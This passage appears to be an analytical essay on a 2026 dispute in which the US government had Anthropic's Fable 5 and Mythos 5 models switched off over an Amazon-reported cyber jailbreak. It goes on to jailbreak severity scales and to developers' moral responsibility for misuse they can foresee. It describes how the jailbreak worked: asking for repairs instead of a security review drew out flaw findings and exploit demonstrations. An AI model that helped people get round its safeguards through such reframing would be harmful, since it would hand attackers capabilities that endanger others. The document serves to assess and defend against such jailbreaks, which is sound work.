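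Accounts of Friday differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

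Anthropic clearly resisted withdrawing the model. It told officials that the bypass was narrow and relatively simple, and that other models could do the same things. It is less clear whether Anthropic also refused to fix the bypass. Its eventual fix took about two weeks, so the company could hardly have finished one in 90 minutes.

Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get the government's approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Breaking the order could bring criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

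In a public statement, Anthropic disagreed that "a narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It said the same standard would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

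The government's position was stronger on Friday morning than it may seem now. A company that both sides trusted had reported a bypass within days of the release, and officials could not yet know how extensive it was. If the report was mistaken, users would lose a few days of access during a short pause. But if it was right and Fable 5 stayed available, attackers might use those days to break into important systems. This is a good argument for pausing Fable 5 while experts checked the report, but it doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose trusted users already had fewer safeguards to get around.

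Officials probably had other concerns. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

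Semafor, a news site, reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. Sacks denied any connection with an earlier dispute in which Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's contract terms.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards,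 and to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks.

### What Amazon found

Anthropic privately showed Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with flaws already in the CVE catalogue, along with new code with flaws they had planted deliberately. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security issues but helped when the researchers asked it for repairs instead. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

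Anthropic's account is a little more worrying, because the company says the model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. People familiar with Amazon's concerns also told reporters that the concerns centred on such demonstrations, known as proofs of concept, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

These descriptions are probably compatible. A script that tests a repair has to try the attack the repair is supposed to stop, so running it on the unrepaired program shows that the attack works. Defenders need such scripts, and an attacker could use one as a starting point, though turning it into a reliable attack on a well-defended company may take much more work.

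Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the single exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work and exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models.

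This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's paper gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. Models may have learned about the catalogued flaws in training, and planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that experts have missed for years. Mythos 5 is dangerous because it can find the very difficult flaws.

Suppose a test contains ten easy flaws, which many models can find, and ten hard ones that only Mythos 5 can find. If repair requests led Fable 5 to all the easy flaws and none of the hard ones, Anthropic would be right that the jailbreak is minor. If they also led it to six of the hard ones, the government would have good reason to worry. A test with only the easy flaws would give the same result in both cases. Anthropic's published comparison covers the flaws in Amazon's report, so it can't rule out the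 second case by itself.

Many security experts took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders value these models than of what Amazon found.

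Moussouris had read the paper, but at Anthropic's invitation. She co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure and handling, and she sits on one of the Commerce Department's own advisory committees, so her qualifications are hard to dispute. According to Axios, the administration responded by portraying her as a "radical Democrat", which doesn't answer her technical argument.

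### Whether the behaviour was unfixable

Moussouris wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" because the researchers had made defensive requests, and a model that refused such requests would be worse at repairing bugs and checking patches. By the end of June, however, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

With a 1% failure rate, an attacker could normally get through by repeating a request. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, in which case repeating the request would gain little. It hasn't published the figures behind this claim.

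Anthropic did block the technique, so Moussouris was wrong if read literally. But her main objection was to the side effects, and Anthropic confirmed that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It didn't say how much more often, and whether the fix was worthwhile depends largely on that figure. If the classifier wrongly flagged an extra one in 1,000 of 10 million coding requests a day, it would interrupt 10,000 of them, which is a lot of disruption for blocking something that weaker models also do. At one in a million, it would interrupt ten, and few people would notice.

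Blocking harmless requests is also less disruptive than it sounds, because Anthropic tells the user and sends the blocked request to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it. A programmer with a harmless bug still gets help, though from a less capable model.

But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests, so someone who repeats Amazon's requests might get much the same answer as before, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. The new classifier adds real protection only if repair requests could have drawn out abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks. This is awkward for Anthropic's account, because the fix achieved little unless the technique exposed something special, in which case the government's concern had some basis. Anthropic could reply that blocking the technique was sensible in case someone found a more dangerous version, or simply that it had to do something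 to get the model back.

Developers could block Amazon's technique, but only by also refusing useful work, so it was "unfixable" only if a fix had to preserve that work. Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan said officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Sacks wrote that the issue "should be easily resolved", which was roughly right about the reported technique but doesn't apply to a demand for perfect safeguards.

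A developer that declines a report because the flaw can't be fixed should therefore say which of these it means. If it means a repair would block too many legitimate requests, it should estimate how many. Anthropic's case for leaving Amazon's jailbreak alone was reasonable, but it depended on how little the jailbreak helped an attacker and how much a repair would hinder defenders. A severity scale is supposed to help judge such questions of degree.

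### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), on which it had been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It rates a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth of capability gain:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on.
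- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The first and third axes are easy to confuse because both involve skill. The first, capability gain, concerns skill at hacking, while the third, ease of weaponization, concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak scores high on capability gain if it would speed up an expert's work, and lower if only some of its answers are correct and an expert has to work out which. A jailbreak could therefore give experts a lot of help but take dozens of carefully written prompts to work.

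An assessor scores capability gain first. If the score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise the assessor adds the scores from the four axes to get one of four levels: CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). The assessor can then raise the level if the calculation seems to underestimate the danger, but can't lower it.

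Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores makes sense on such a scale because adding points is equivalent to multiplying the factors they stand for. For example, if every extra point on any axis tripled the danger, a jailbreak with three more points than another would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as dangerous. But adding a zero leaves the total unchanged, so without the special rule for zero capability gain, a useless jailbreak could still reach a high level by being broad, easy to use and widely known.

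Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of Java software that was made public in December 2021. In two of its examples, a jailbreak leads a model to find the flaw at that time, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could have found it. Both jailbreaks would count as serious. In a third example, a jailbreak leads a present-day model to the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak gives attackers no added capability and is rated CJS-0.

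For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It is also creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Anthropic makes no similar promise for lower levels, so someone who reports a medium-rated jailbreak still won't know whether or when to expect a fix.

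### Scoring the Amazon finding

The two sides' views of Amazon's jailbreak lead to very different scores. Anthropic's evidence is that weaker models produced the same results. Government officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains the fear that people who would misuse such capabilities could get them.

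| Axis | On Anthropic's evidence | On the government's view |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration | High, because the technique gives access to abilities that only Mythos-class models have |
| Breadth | Not scored | Moderate, because it revealed several flaws but within one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Fairly low, because the researchers needed several manual steps |
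| Discoverability | Not scored | High, because the requests were ordinary ones |
| Level | CJS-0 | Well above CJS-0 |

The scores on the last three axes in the right-hand column are estimates, and reasonable people could set them a point or so higher or lower. The result depends far more on the capability gain, which the two sides disagreed about. A shared scale would not have ended the dispute in June, but both sides would have known to test whether the technique could make Fable 5 find flaws that other models miss, and testers with access to both models could have started that day.

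The dispute also raised the jailbreak's discoverability, which would have made a serious jailbreak more serious. At first, only a few people at Amazon, at Anthropic and in the government knew Amazon's technique. Within days it was the subject of articles around the world, and Moussouris had publicly described the requests so that others could judge whether they were dangerous.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

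In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which developers share safety information, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* reports that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

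The framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware could not confirm whether Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, helped write it. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. An assessor scores each of the four factors from 0 to 3, and the combined scores produce a rating from low to critical.

| Score | Zero means | Three means |
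|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools | The model can attack about as well as it could without safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one action or target and can't be adapted | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to guide the model throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
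| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

On the government's view, Amazon's jailbreak might score 3 for capability gain, 1 for scope, 1 for deployment and 3 for discovery, a total of 8 out of 12. The scope score is low because finding flaws and demonstrating them are closely related tasks. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain is again zero.

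The most important difference is how much weight capability gain carries. Anthropic's draft gives it a special role only when it is zero, while the Forum's framework uses it as both a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores. Anthropic's draft could therefore give quite a high rating to a jailbreak that works on everything and is widely available online, even if it gives attackers only slightly more than they already had, because the other three scores are high. The Forum's ceiling should keep that jailbreak's rating down. Its floor should keep the rating up for a jailbreak that makes Fable 5 as dangerous as Mythos 5 but is narrow and hard to find.

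The Forum's approach seems better for deciding what to fix first. Likelihood can change as soon as somebody posts a secret jailbreak, while the capability gain stays the same until other tools offer the same capability. But the floor and ceiling make any mistake about capability gain more serious, and the Amazon case shows how hard it can be to agree on that score.

The Forum stresses that a jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful, and that developers should still handle it under their usual policies and ordinary security ratings. Without this warning, a developer could easily treat "zero" or "informational" as permission to close a report.

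### An older scale with a different idea of severity

The bounty company 0DIN had already developed a scale of its own, which it uses to sort the jailbreaks that people send in. Its score runs from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives an example that amounts to the formula

10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

where V is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects and M is the share of tested models. R is the share of forbidden subjects on which it works, and F measures the quality of the forbidden answers. In the example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces answers of 80% quality. It scores 6.95.

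Suppose a second jailbreak works perfectly on every subject but affects only one model from one vendor. It scores 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 6.65, slightly less than the first. But if that model were Fable 5 and the first jailbreak worked only on older, weaker models, most people would worry far more about the second.

0DIN's formula doesn't account for what attackers can already do. Weaker models can reproduce Amazon's results, which lowers the CJS level to zero but could raise the 0DIN score, since the same requests would affect more models and vendors. The two scales have different purposes, so neither is mistaken. 0DIN's score helps identify the techniques that the most companies need to hear about. It is a poor guide to whether a government should restrict a model, because it doesn't measure how much danger a jailbreak adds.

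0DIN also doesn't score jailbreaks based on role-play. On the page for its scoring software, it calls them "theoretically infinite in variation" and too unbounded to score rigorously. Google made a similar argument when it excluded jailbreaks from its bounty. Excluding role-play makes 0DIN's scores more consistent, but it also means a technique can work very well and receive no score.

### Problems with a moving baseline

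Capability gain is measured relative to what else is available, so a jailbreak's score can fall as other tools improve, even if the model and the jailbreak stay the same. This is the right way to measure the gain for an attacker choosing between tools today, because blocking a jailbreak prevents little harm if the jailbroken model does nothing that a free program can't do. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone overload a website with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak scores zero unless it makes the attack better.

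But a falling score also gives developers a reason to delay. Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight models, which anyone can download, to match Fable and Mythos within months. If a developer receives a serious jailbreak report in July and doesn't act on it, and an open-weight model with the same ability comes out in November, the capability gain drops to zero. The developer can then close the report as informational, although attackers had an advantage for four months. Developers could prevent this by recording the score on the day the report arrives and publishing how long they took to act on it.

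Developers could also use one another as excuses. If two companies have equally capable models and each hears of a jailbreak that unlocks the same attacks, each can truthfully say that attackers could jailbreak the other's model. Both jailbreaks then score zero and neither company acts, even though attackers would lose the ability if both did.

This problem could arise in practice because, according to Tom's Hardware, the alternatives that count under the Forum's framework include models with fewer safeguards. Grok 4.5 was far easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 in FAR.AI's tests, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. An attacker who can use Grok 4.5 for a task gains little from a jailbroken Fable 5. But if that lowered the score of every Fable 5 jailbreak for the same task, one company's weak safeguards would reduce the pressure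 on all the others to fix their jailbreaks.

0DIN excludes Grok, Mistral and Command R from its scoring on questions about illegal drugs and copyright because these models allow too much and would distort the results. The newer scales could similarly include in their baseline tools that nobody can withdraw, such as open-weight models and published attack software, and exclude weaknesses that another company could still repair.

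A low capability gain also doesn't mean the ability is safe. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model in a demonstration to "completely ransomware a machine". If Fable 5 did the same after a jailbreak, the jailbreak would score lower because the weaker model could already do it. It might be better to ask why the weaker model did it.

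### Who does the scoring, and for which harms

In the Amazon case, Anthropic chose the models for the comparison, ran the tests and interpreted the results, though it had a great deal to lose if the jailbreak turned out to be serious. Amazon was hardly neutral either. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic before its report led to the shutdown, and it then helped Anthropic draft the scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to developers grading reports about their own models. A published scale meets only part of that objection, because outsiders usually still can't see the jailbreak being graded.

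Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, a government body, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is useful support, though it comes through Anthropic and concerns the safeguards as a whole, which could be very strong and still have one serious gap.

The rule against lowering a CJS level gives some protection against a developer that wants to play down a report, but little if the developer enters a zero for capability gain at the start. A zero should therefore require stronger evidence than any other score. The rules could require the developer to name the tools that match the jailbroken model and let an independent tester repeat the comparison, including on harder tasks than the finder tried. Anthropic did name the models it used, so a tester could start with those.

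Anthropic's draft and the Forum's framework cover only cyberattacks, so neither provides a score for a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Changing the examples wouldn't be enough to extend the scales to chemical weapons. In cybersecurity, a tester can run an exploit on a spare computer to see whether it works, then give the same task to another model. Nobody can responsibly test instructions for a chemical weapon that way, so assessors would have to rely on experts' opinions about whether the answer is correct and what it adds to published information.

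0DIN's scale does extend to these subjects. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, March 2026) describes modules for chemical and biological threats and several other kinds of harmful content. Each module rates how much prohibited content an answer contains, from 0 to 100. However, an answer could score high by repeating a textbook, so the score doesn't show how much an attacker gains.

### When the lack of a repair makes a jailbreak worse

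Anthropic's draft gives several reasons for raising a jailbreak's level above the calculated one. The jailbreak may have produced something exceptionally dangerous, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or it may become more dangerous when combined with other unresolved findings. The level can also go up if no near-term mitigation exists because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch.

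One reason the bounty programmes at OpenAI and Google reject some reports is that the problem can't be fixed soon. Such a jailbreak could therefore be rated more serious on Anthropic's scale but be less likely to earn its finder a bounty.

These rules don't strictly contradict each other. A bounty pays for information a company can use, and a flaw the company can't fix may be of little immediate use. A severity rating should reflect how long people will remain exposed. CVSS version 3.1 similarly has an optional adjustment that lowers a score once an official fix exists. The danger is that a company will treat a bounty decision as a severity rating and conclude that a report it won't pay for needs no attention.

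It is also unclear whether, under the draft, an assessor could raise the level of a jailbreak that has no near-term repair if scoring has already stopped because the capability gain is zero. Amazon's finding is an example. If Moussouris was right that nobody could remove the underlying ability without harming defenders, the lack of a repair was a reason to raise the finding's level, but on Anthropic's evidence the scoring had already ended. The more sensible reading is that a jailbreak with no capability gain stays at CJS-0 however hard it is to repair, but that the developer should score it again whenever it releases a more capable model with the same weakness.

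## Whether developers are morally responsible for misuse they can foresee

A severity scale rates how much a jailbreak would help an attacker, not whether a developer that knew of the jailbreak and declined to fix it shares responsibility for a resulting attack. Suppose a researcher reports that a jailbreak gets a model to write working ransomware, and the developer reproduces the jailbreak but closes the report as "won't fix". Three months later, an extortionist uses the same technique to produce ransomware that shuts down a hospital's computers, and patients are harmed.

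The extortionist is obviously to blame. The argument that the developer shares responsibility has four premises:

1. The developer could foresee this kind of misuse, and the report told it how the misuse could happen.
2. It could have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost.
3. Its product contributed to the harm.
4. The extortionist's free choice doesn't cancel that contribution.

Philosophers have debated similar arguments about dual-use research, which people can use for harm as well as good. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* gives the example of physicists who were unsure whether to work on the first atomic bomb because they feared how others might use it. Most of this literature concerns scientists, but much of it also applies to companies that release powerful models.

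### Blame, prevention and repair

Calling the developer responsible can mean at least three things. It can mean that the developer is to blame for acting wrongly in March. It can also mean that the developer has a duty to prevent further harm, such as by blocking the jailbreak before anyone else uses it. Or it can mean that the developer has a duty to repair the damage already done, which might include giving investigators its records or helping to pay for the hospital's recovery.

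A developer can have one of these responsibilities without the others. If it was already testing a sensible fix when the extortionist struck, it may deserve no blame, but it should still finish the fix and help the investigators.

Suzanne Uniacke, in a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, argues that a person who gives someone else the means or opportunity to commit a harmful act is accountable for that act if she could reasonably foresee it. One of her examples is a bartender who takes due care but will almost certainly, at some point, serve a customer who then drives drunk. The bartender must consider this when deciding how to act, and is to blame if she has no justification or excuse. She has a stronger duty than other people to prevent the harm because she helped make it possible. On this view, a developer can have a special duty to prevent misuse even if it was right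 to release the model.

### What the developer knew

*The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (Douglas, 2003) distinguishes two ways of being at fault for unintended harm. Someone who sets fire to a dry field to clear brush, without thinking about how to control the fire, is negligent. Someone who knows the fire may spread, but decides not to care and lights it anyway, is reckless. Both are responsible for the damage if the fire escapes.

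A jailbreak report can turn a developer's negligence into recklessness. Before the report, the developer may have failed to think about this kind of attack. Afterwards it knows about the jailbreak, so leaving it in place is reckless if the risk is unreasonable.

Every developer knows that its model probably has unreported jailbreaks. That knowledge alone can't be enough for blame, or releasing any general-purpose model would be reckless, however well the developer protected it. But the developer should still take general precautions, such as monitoring accounts and giving people a way to report what they find. Once it knows of a particular jailbreak, it has to decide how to respond to it.

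*Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) describes an experiment in which researchers' knowledge changed in a similar way. Australian scientists trying to make an infectious contraceptive for mice accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. The same method might also make smallpox resistant to vaccines. Miller and Selgelid think that arguably nobody could realistically have predicted this danger beforehand. But once the scientists had the result, they had to decide whether to publish it, and they could no longer say that the danger was unforeseeable.

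A developer might prefer not to know how serious a risk is, but Douglas quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who counted "willful blindness to the magnitude of the risk" as a kind of negligence. If a company gives people no way to explain how a jailbreak works, its ignorance is partly its own choice. In 2005, science academies from more than 60 countries endorsed a similar principle, that a scientist's good conscience doesn't justify ignoring possible misuse. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reprints their statement.

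However, a developer that receives a report doesn't yet know whether it is true. A company that gets thousands of reports a year, many of them wrong, isn't reckless if a correct one waits a week for someone to read it. The developer in the example doesn't have this excuse, because it had reproduced the jailbreak.

A developer can foresee misuse without knowing who will use the jailbreak or when, just as a bartender can foresee drunk driving without knowing which customer will do it. Suppose 300 million people use a model, and one in 10 million of them would use the jailbreak for a serious crime. That makes 30 people on average, so the developer can be almost certain there is at least one. If the rate were one in 10 billion, the chance of at least one such user would be only about 3%. The chance also depends on the number of users, so the same jailbreak can make misuse nearly certain on a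 popular service and unlikely on a small one.

### The cost of doing more

Taking a known risk can be justified. Douglas contrasts speeding through a city for fun with speeding to get a seriously injured person to hospital. Whether a developer was reckless to leave a flaw unfixed therefore depends on what the repair would have required and what people would have lost.

Much of the harm from a fix often falls on legitimate users. A classifier strict enough to stop an extortionist from attacking a hospital might also stop a consultant who would have found the hospital's weaknesses first. If the fix would have caused more harm than it prevented, the developer was right to decline it, even if someone later used the jailbreak.

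But even if a model does more good than harm, its developer would also have to show that it had no reasonable way to prevent more of the harm while keeping most of the benefits. This requirement draws on the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic moral thought that sometimes permits an action with a foreseen bad effect. As Uniacke describes the doctrine, the agent must not intend the bad effect, and the good effect must be important enough to compensate for it. Uniacke notes that fuller versions also require the agent to avoid the bad effect if she can get the good one without it.

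Miller and Selgelid recommend looking for an option that avoids the trade-off. For example, scientists with a dangerous result could publish it without the details needed to repeat the experiment, and share those only with people who have security clearance. Greater security may also cost money without reducing anyone's freedom. A developer could similarly pay to verify its customers or investigate suspicious accounts more quickly. If it refuses because these measures are expensive, it can't claim it declined the report to protect legitimate users.

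Miller and Selgelid suggest a crude estimate of a danger: its probability multiplied by the harm it would cause. Suppose a repair would cost $2 million and an attack would do $500 million of damage. The repair is worth paying for if it reduces the chance of an attack by more than 0.4 percentage points. But if the developer's experts put the reduction anywhere between 0.1 and 2 points, the expected saving could be anything from $500,000 to $10 million.

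Miller and Selgelid warn against trusting such probabilities too much, partly because attackers and defenders react to one another. When the estimates could justify either repairing or declining, it matters who would be harmed by a mistake. An unnecessary repair would cost the company and its customers $2 million, but if the developer wrongly declines, most of the damage falls on the hospital and its patients, who weren't consulted. This seems a good reason to lean towards the repair, at least when it doesn't block much useful work.

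A developer that says a repair would cost too much may be assuming that the model must stay available to everyone. But Anthropic, for example, offered Claude Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. People debate whether the remaining smallpox samples should be kept at all, as well as how to guard them. Developers can likewise ask whether a model should have a dangerous ability at all.

Withholding an ability has drawbacks too. Some scientists want to keep samples of the smallpox virus so that they can study it in case the disease returns, and if an ability were limited to trusted partners, many small hospitals would never qualify. But a developer that chose to sell a risky ability to the public is partly responsible for how expensive the problem later became to fix.

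### When the same help was available elsewhere

Developers often argue that the attacker could have got the same help from another model, as Anthropic did about the jailbreak Amazon found. They may conclude that their product made no difference to the victim, such as a hospital.

Rival companies could each make this excuse, as they could when scoring capability gain. If ten companies sold models that the extortionist could have used, and the excuse fully cleared each of them, none would be responsible, even though together they could have stopped him.

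A product can contribute to a harm that would have happened without it. Uniacke gives the example of a bartender who serves a customer enough to make him drunk. The customer could have got drunk elsewhere, but Uniacke still considers the bartender accountable. The company whose model wrote the ransomware likewise contributed to the attack, regardless of what the other nine would have done.

The availability of the same help elsewhere is more relevant to whether a repair was worth making. If blocking the jailbreak would only have sent the extortionist to a free program that does the job equally well, the repair would have protected nobody, and even a small inconvenience to legitimate users could be reason enough not to make it. This argument is much weaker if the alternative is a competitor's model that the competitor could also repair.

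Seumas Miller, in a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, argues that scientists and their institutions have a joint responsibility to prevent the misuse of knowledge they produce together. Companies whose models can all write the same ransomware could have a similar responsibility. One company can't meet it alone, but it can share what it knows about a jailbreak and fix its own model if the others agree to do the same.

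When Anthropic decides what to block, it gives some weight to whether the same help is available elsewhere. Anthropic considers it beneficial to let Claude Fable 5 find and fix a software flaw that many widely available models can find. But it aims to block all help with developing ransomware, even help that other tools already give, on the grounds that such work offers far more to attackers than to defenders. This seems right, because refusing to write ransomware harms legitimate users so little that it is worthwhile even if it stops only a few attackers.

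### The attacker's own choice

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves someone who acted earlier of criminal responsibility for the result. The second person must intend to exploit the situation the first one created, and the two must not be acting together. The extortionist fits this description, since nobody forced or tricked him and he knew what the software would do. Summers's *Commonsense Causation in the Law* draws on experimental psychology to show that Hart and Honoré's emphasis on choice has good empirical support. Many people would therefore probably say that the extortionist, not the developer, caused the harm.

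Other judgements are hard to explain this way. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article about causation in criminal law, discusses a gunman who used a hostage as a human shield. A police officer fired at him and killed the hostage. The gunman was still responsible for her death, even though the officer chose to fire and was careless enough to be at fault too.

The article's preferred approach is based on Feinberg's work. Feinberg thought that the more "expectable" someone's behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the link between another person's earlier act and the harm, even if the behaviour is voluntary. He also considered how strongly the earlier person had pushed the later one to act. If a slight push was enough, the act is mainly the later person's own.

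These considerations conflict in the hospital case. Misuse of a working jailbreak on a popular service is highly predictable, which counts against the developer. In the developer's favor, the extortionist already wanted money before he opened the chat, and the model only helped him get it.

The most reasonable conclusion is that the attacker's choice reduces the developer's responsibility without removing it. Miller also says that a person may be less morally responsible for an outcome that someone else directly causes. The developer never wanted the attack and probably forbade it in its terms of use. But a rule that the developer knows is easy to get around does little to prevent harm, so it doesn't excuse the developer, just as a sign against drunk driving wouldn't excuse a bartender who kept serving a customer holding car keys.

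The developer might add that in March it merely declined to act, and that people are usually less responsible for harm they fail to prevent than for harm they help cause. This argument may hold for a company that sold a program years ago and can no longer change it. It is less convincing for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer was still supplying the service in June, and its computers produced the ransomware.

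### When many people had a part

The developer is rarely the only party involved besides the person misusing the model. Another company may have built the application, a customer may have chosen its settings, and several employees may have handled the report. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about government officials. He argued that individual officials, not only the one at the top, can still be personally responsible for what they contributed, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

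On this view, an engineer who accurately reports that a jailbreak works has done her part. A manager who reads her report and closes it to meet a launch date is responsible for that decision, even if company policy allowed it. Involving more people doesn't necessarily reduce each person's responsibility. If two managers both knew about the jailbreak and each could have blocked it, neither can claim to be only half responsible.

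Companies also divide responsibility among themselves and their customers. In the calendar case, Anthropic relied on users to be careful, and in the MCP case it relied on the companies that build products with the protocol. LayerX and OX Security, which reported those flaws, thought Anthropic was leaving too much to others.

Some division of responsibility is reasonable, since a developer can't inspect every application. John Forge, writing in the same book as Uniacke and Miller, gives the example of a railway guard who must check that the doors are closed before a train leaves. A passenger who notices an open door should probably close it, but people will blame the guard if someone falls out, because checking the doors is his job. This division works because everybody knows that the job is the guard's, and he is able to do it.

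Douglas also compares scientists with defence lawyers, who don't have to report a client's past crimes. The legal system can excuse lawyers because it gives other people the job of uncovering crime. She thinks scientists have no such excuse, because nobody else can take over the job of thinking about what their work might do. *When should innovation take an ethical pause* (University of Waterloo, 2014) quotes her on scientists who say "I just develop the technology" and leave its use to others.

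The same standard should apply when a developer divides responsibility with the companies that use its model. If it expects an application's maker to block an attack, the maker has to know about the attack and be able to stop it. When a developer declines a report without telling these companies, they don't know that they are expected to block the attack. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) similarly asks who is in a position to notice a risk and what they are able or willing to do about it. When someone reports a jailbreak privately, the developer may be the only party that can notice the risk.

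Douglas also says that scientists can hand over more of this responsibility only by giving up some of their freedom to decide how they work, because whoever took it on would need the power to overrule them. Developers currently write their own threat models and decide which reports to accept. As long as they keep that power, their claim that someone else is responsible for the consequences is weak.

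### Harming others, harming oneself and being attacked

People often use "misuse" for three situations: a user harms other people, as in the hospital case; a user jailbreaks a model and harms only himself; or an outsider attacks the user through a prompt injection.

The duty to prevent misuse is strong when the user harms others, because the victims did not consent and can't protect themselves by changing a setting. Whether the developer is also to blame depends mainly on how burdensome a fix would be. Declining to act on a report about ransomware would be hard to defend if an easy fix existed, but declining to act on one about slightly better phishing emails might be reasonable.

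When the user harms himself, his own choice matters much more. Suppose an adult jailbreaks a model to learn about taking a dangerous recreational drug, understands the risk and takes the drug. Respecting his freedom means accepting that the decision was mainly his. Blocking the subject completely could also withhold safety information from people who will take the drug anyway. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, a British case about a man who injected himself with a drug, the House of Lords held that an informed adult's voluntary act is his own and that the supplier did not cause it.

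*Novus Actus and Beyond* doubts that an addict craving his next dose is a good example of free choice, and many people who harm themselves are in a similar position. A child or someone in a mental health crisis may get past a safeguard by claiming that a question is for a story. This shows that the safeguard was weak, but it doesn't show that the user made an informed decision. If the developer knows that vulnerable people use this jailbreak, its duty to act is nearly as strong as when a user harms others.

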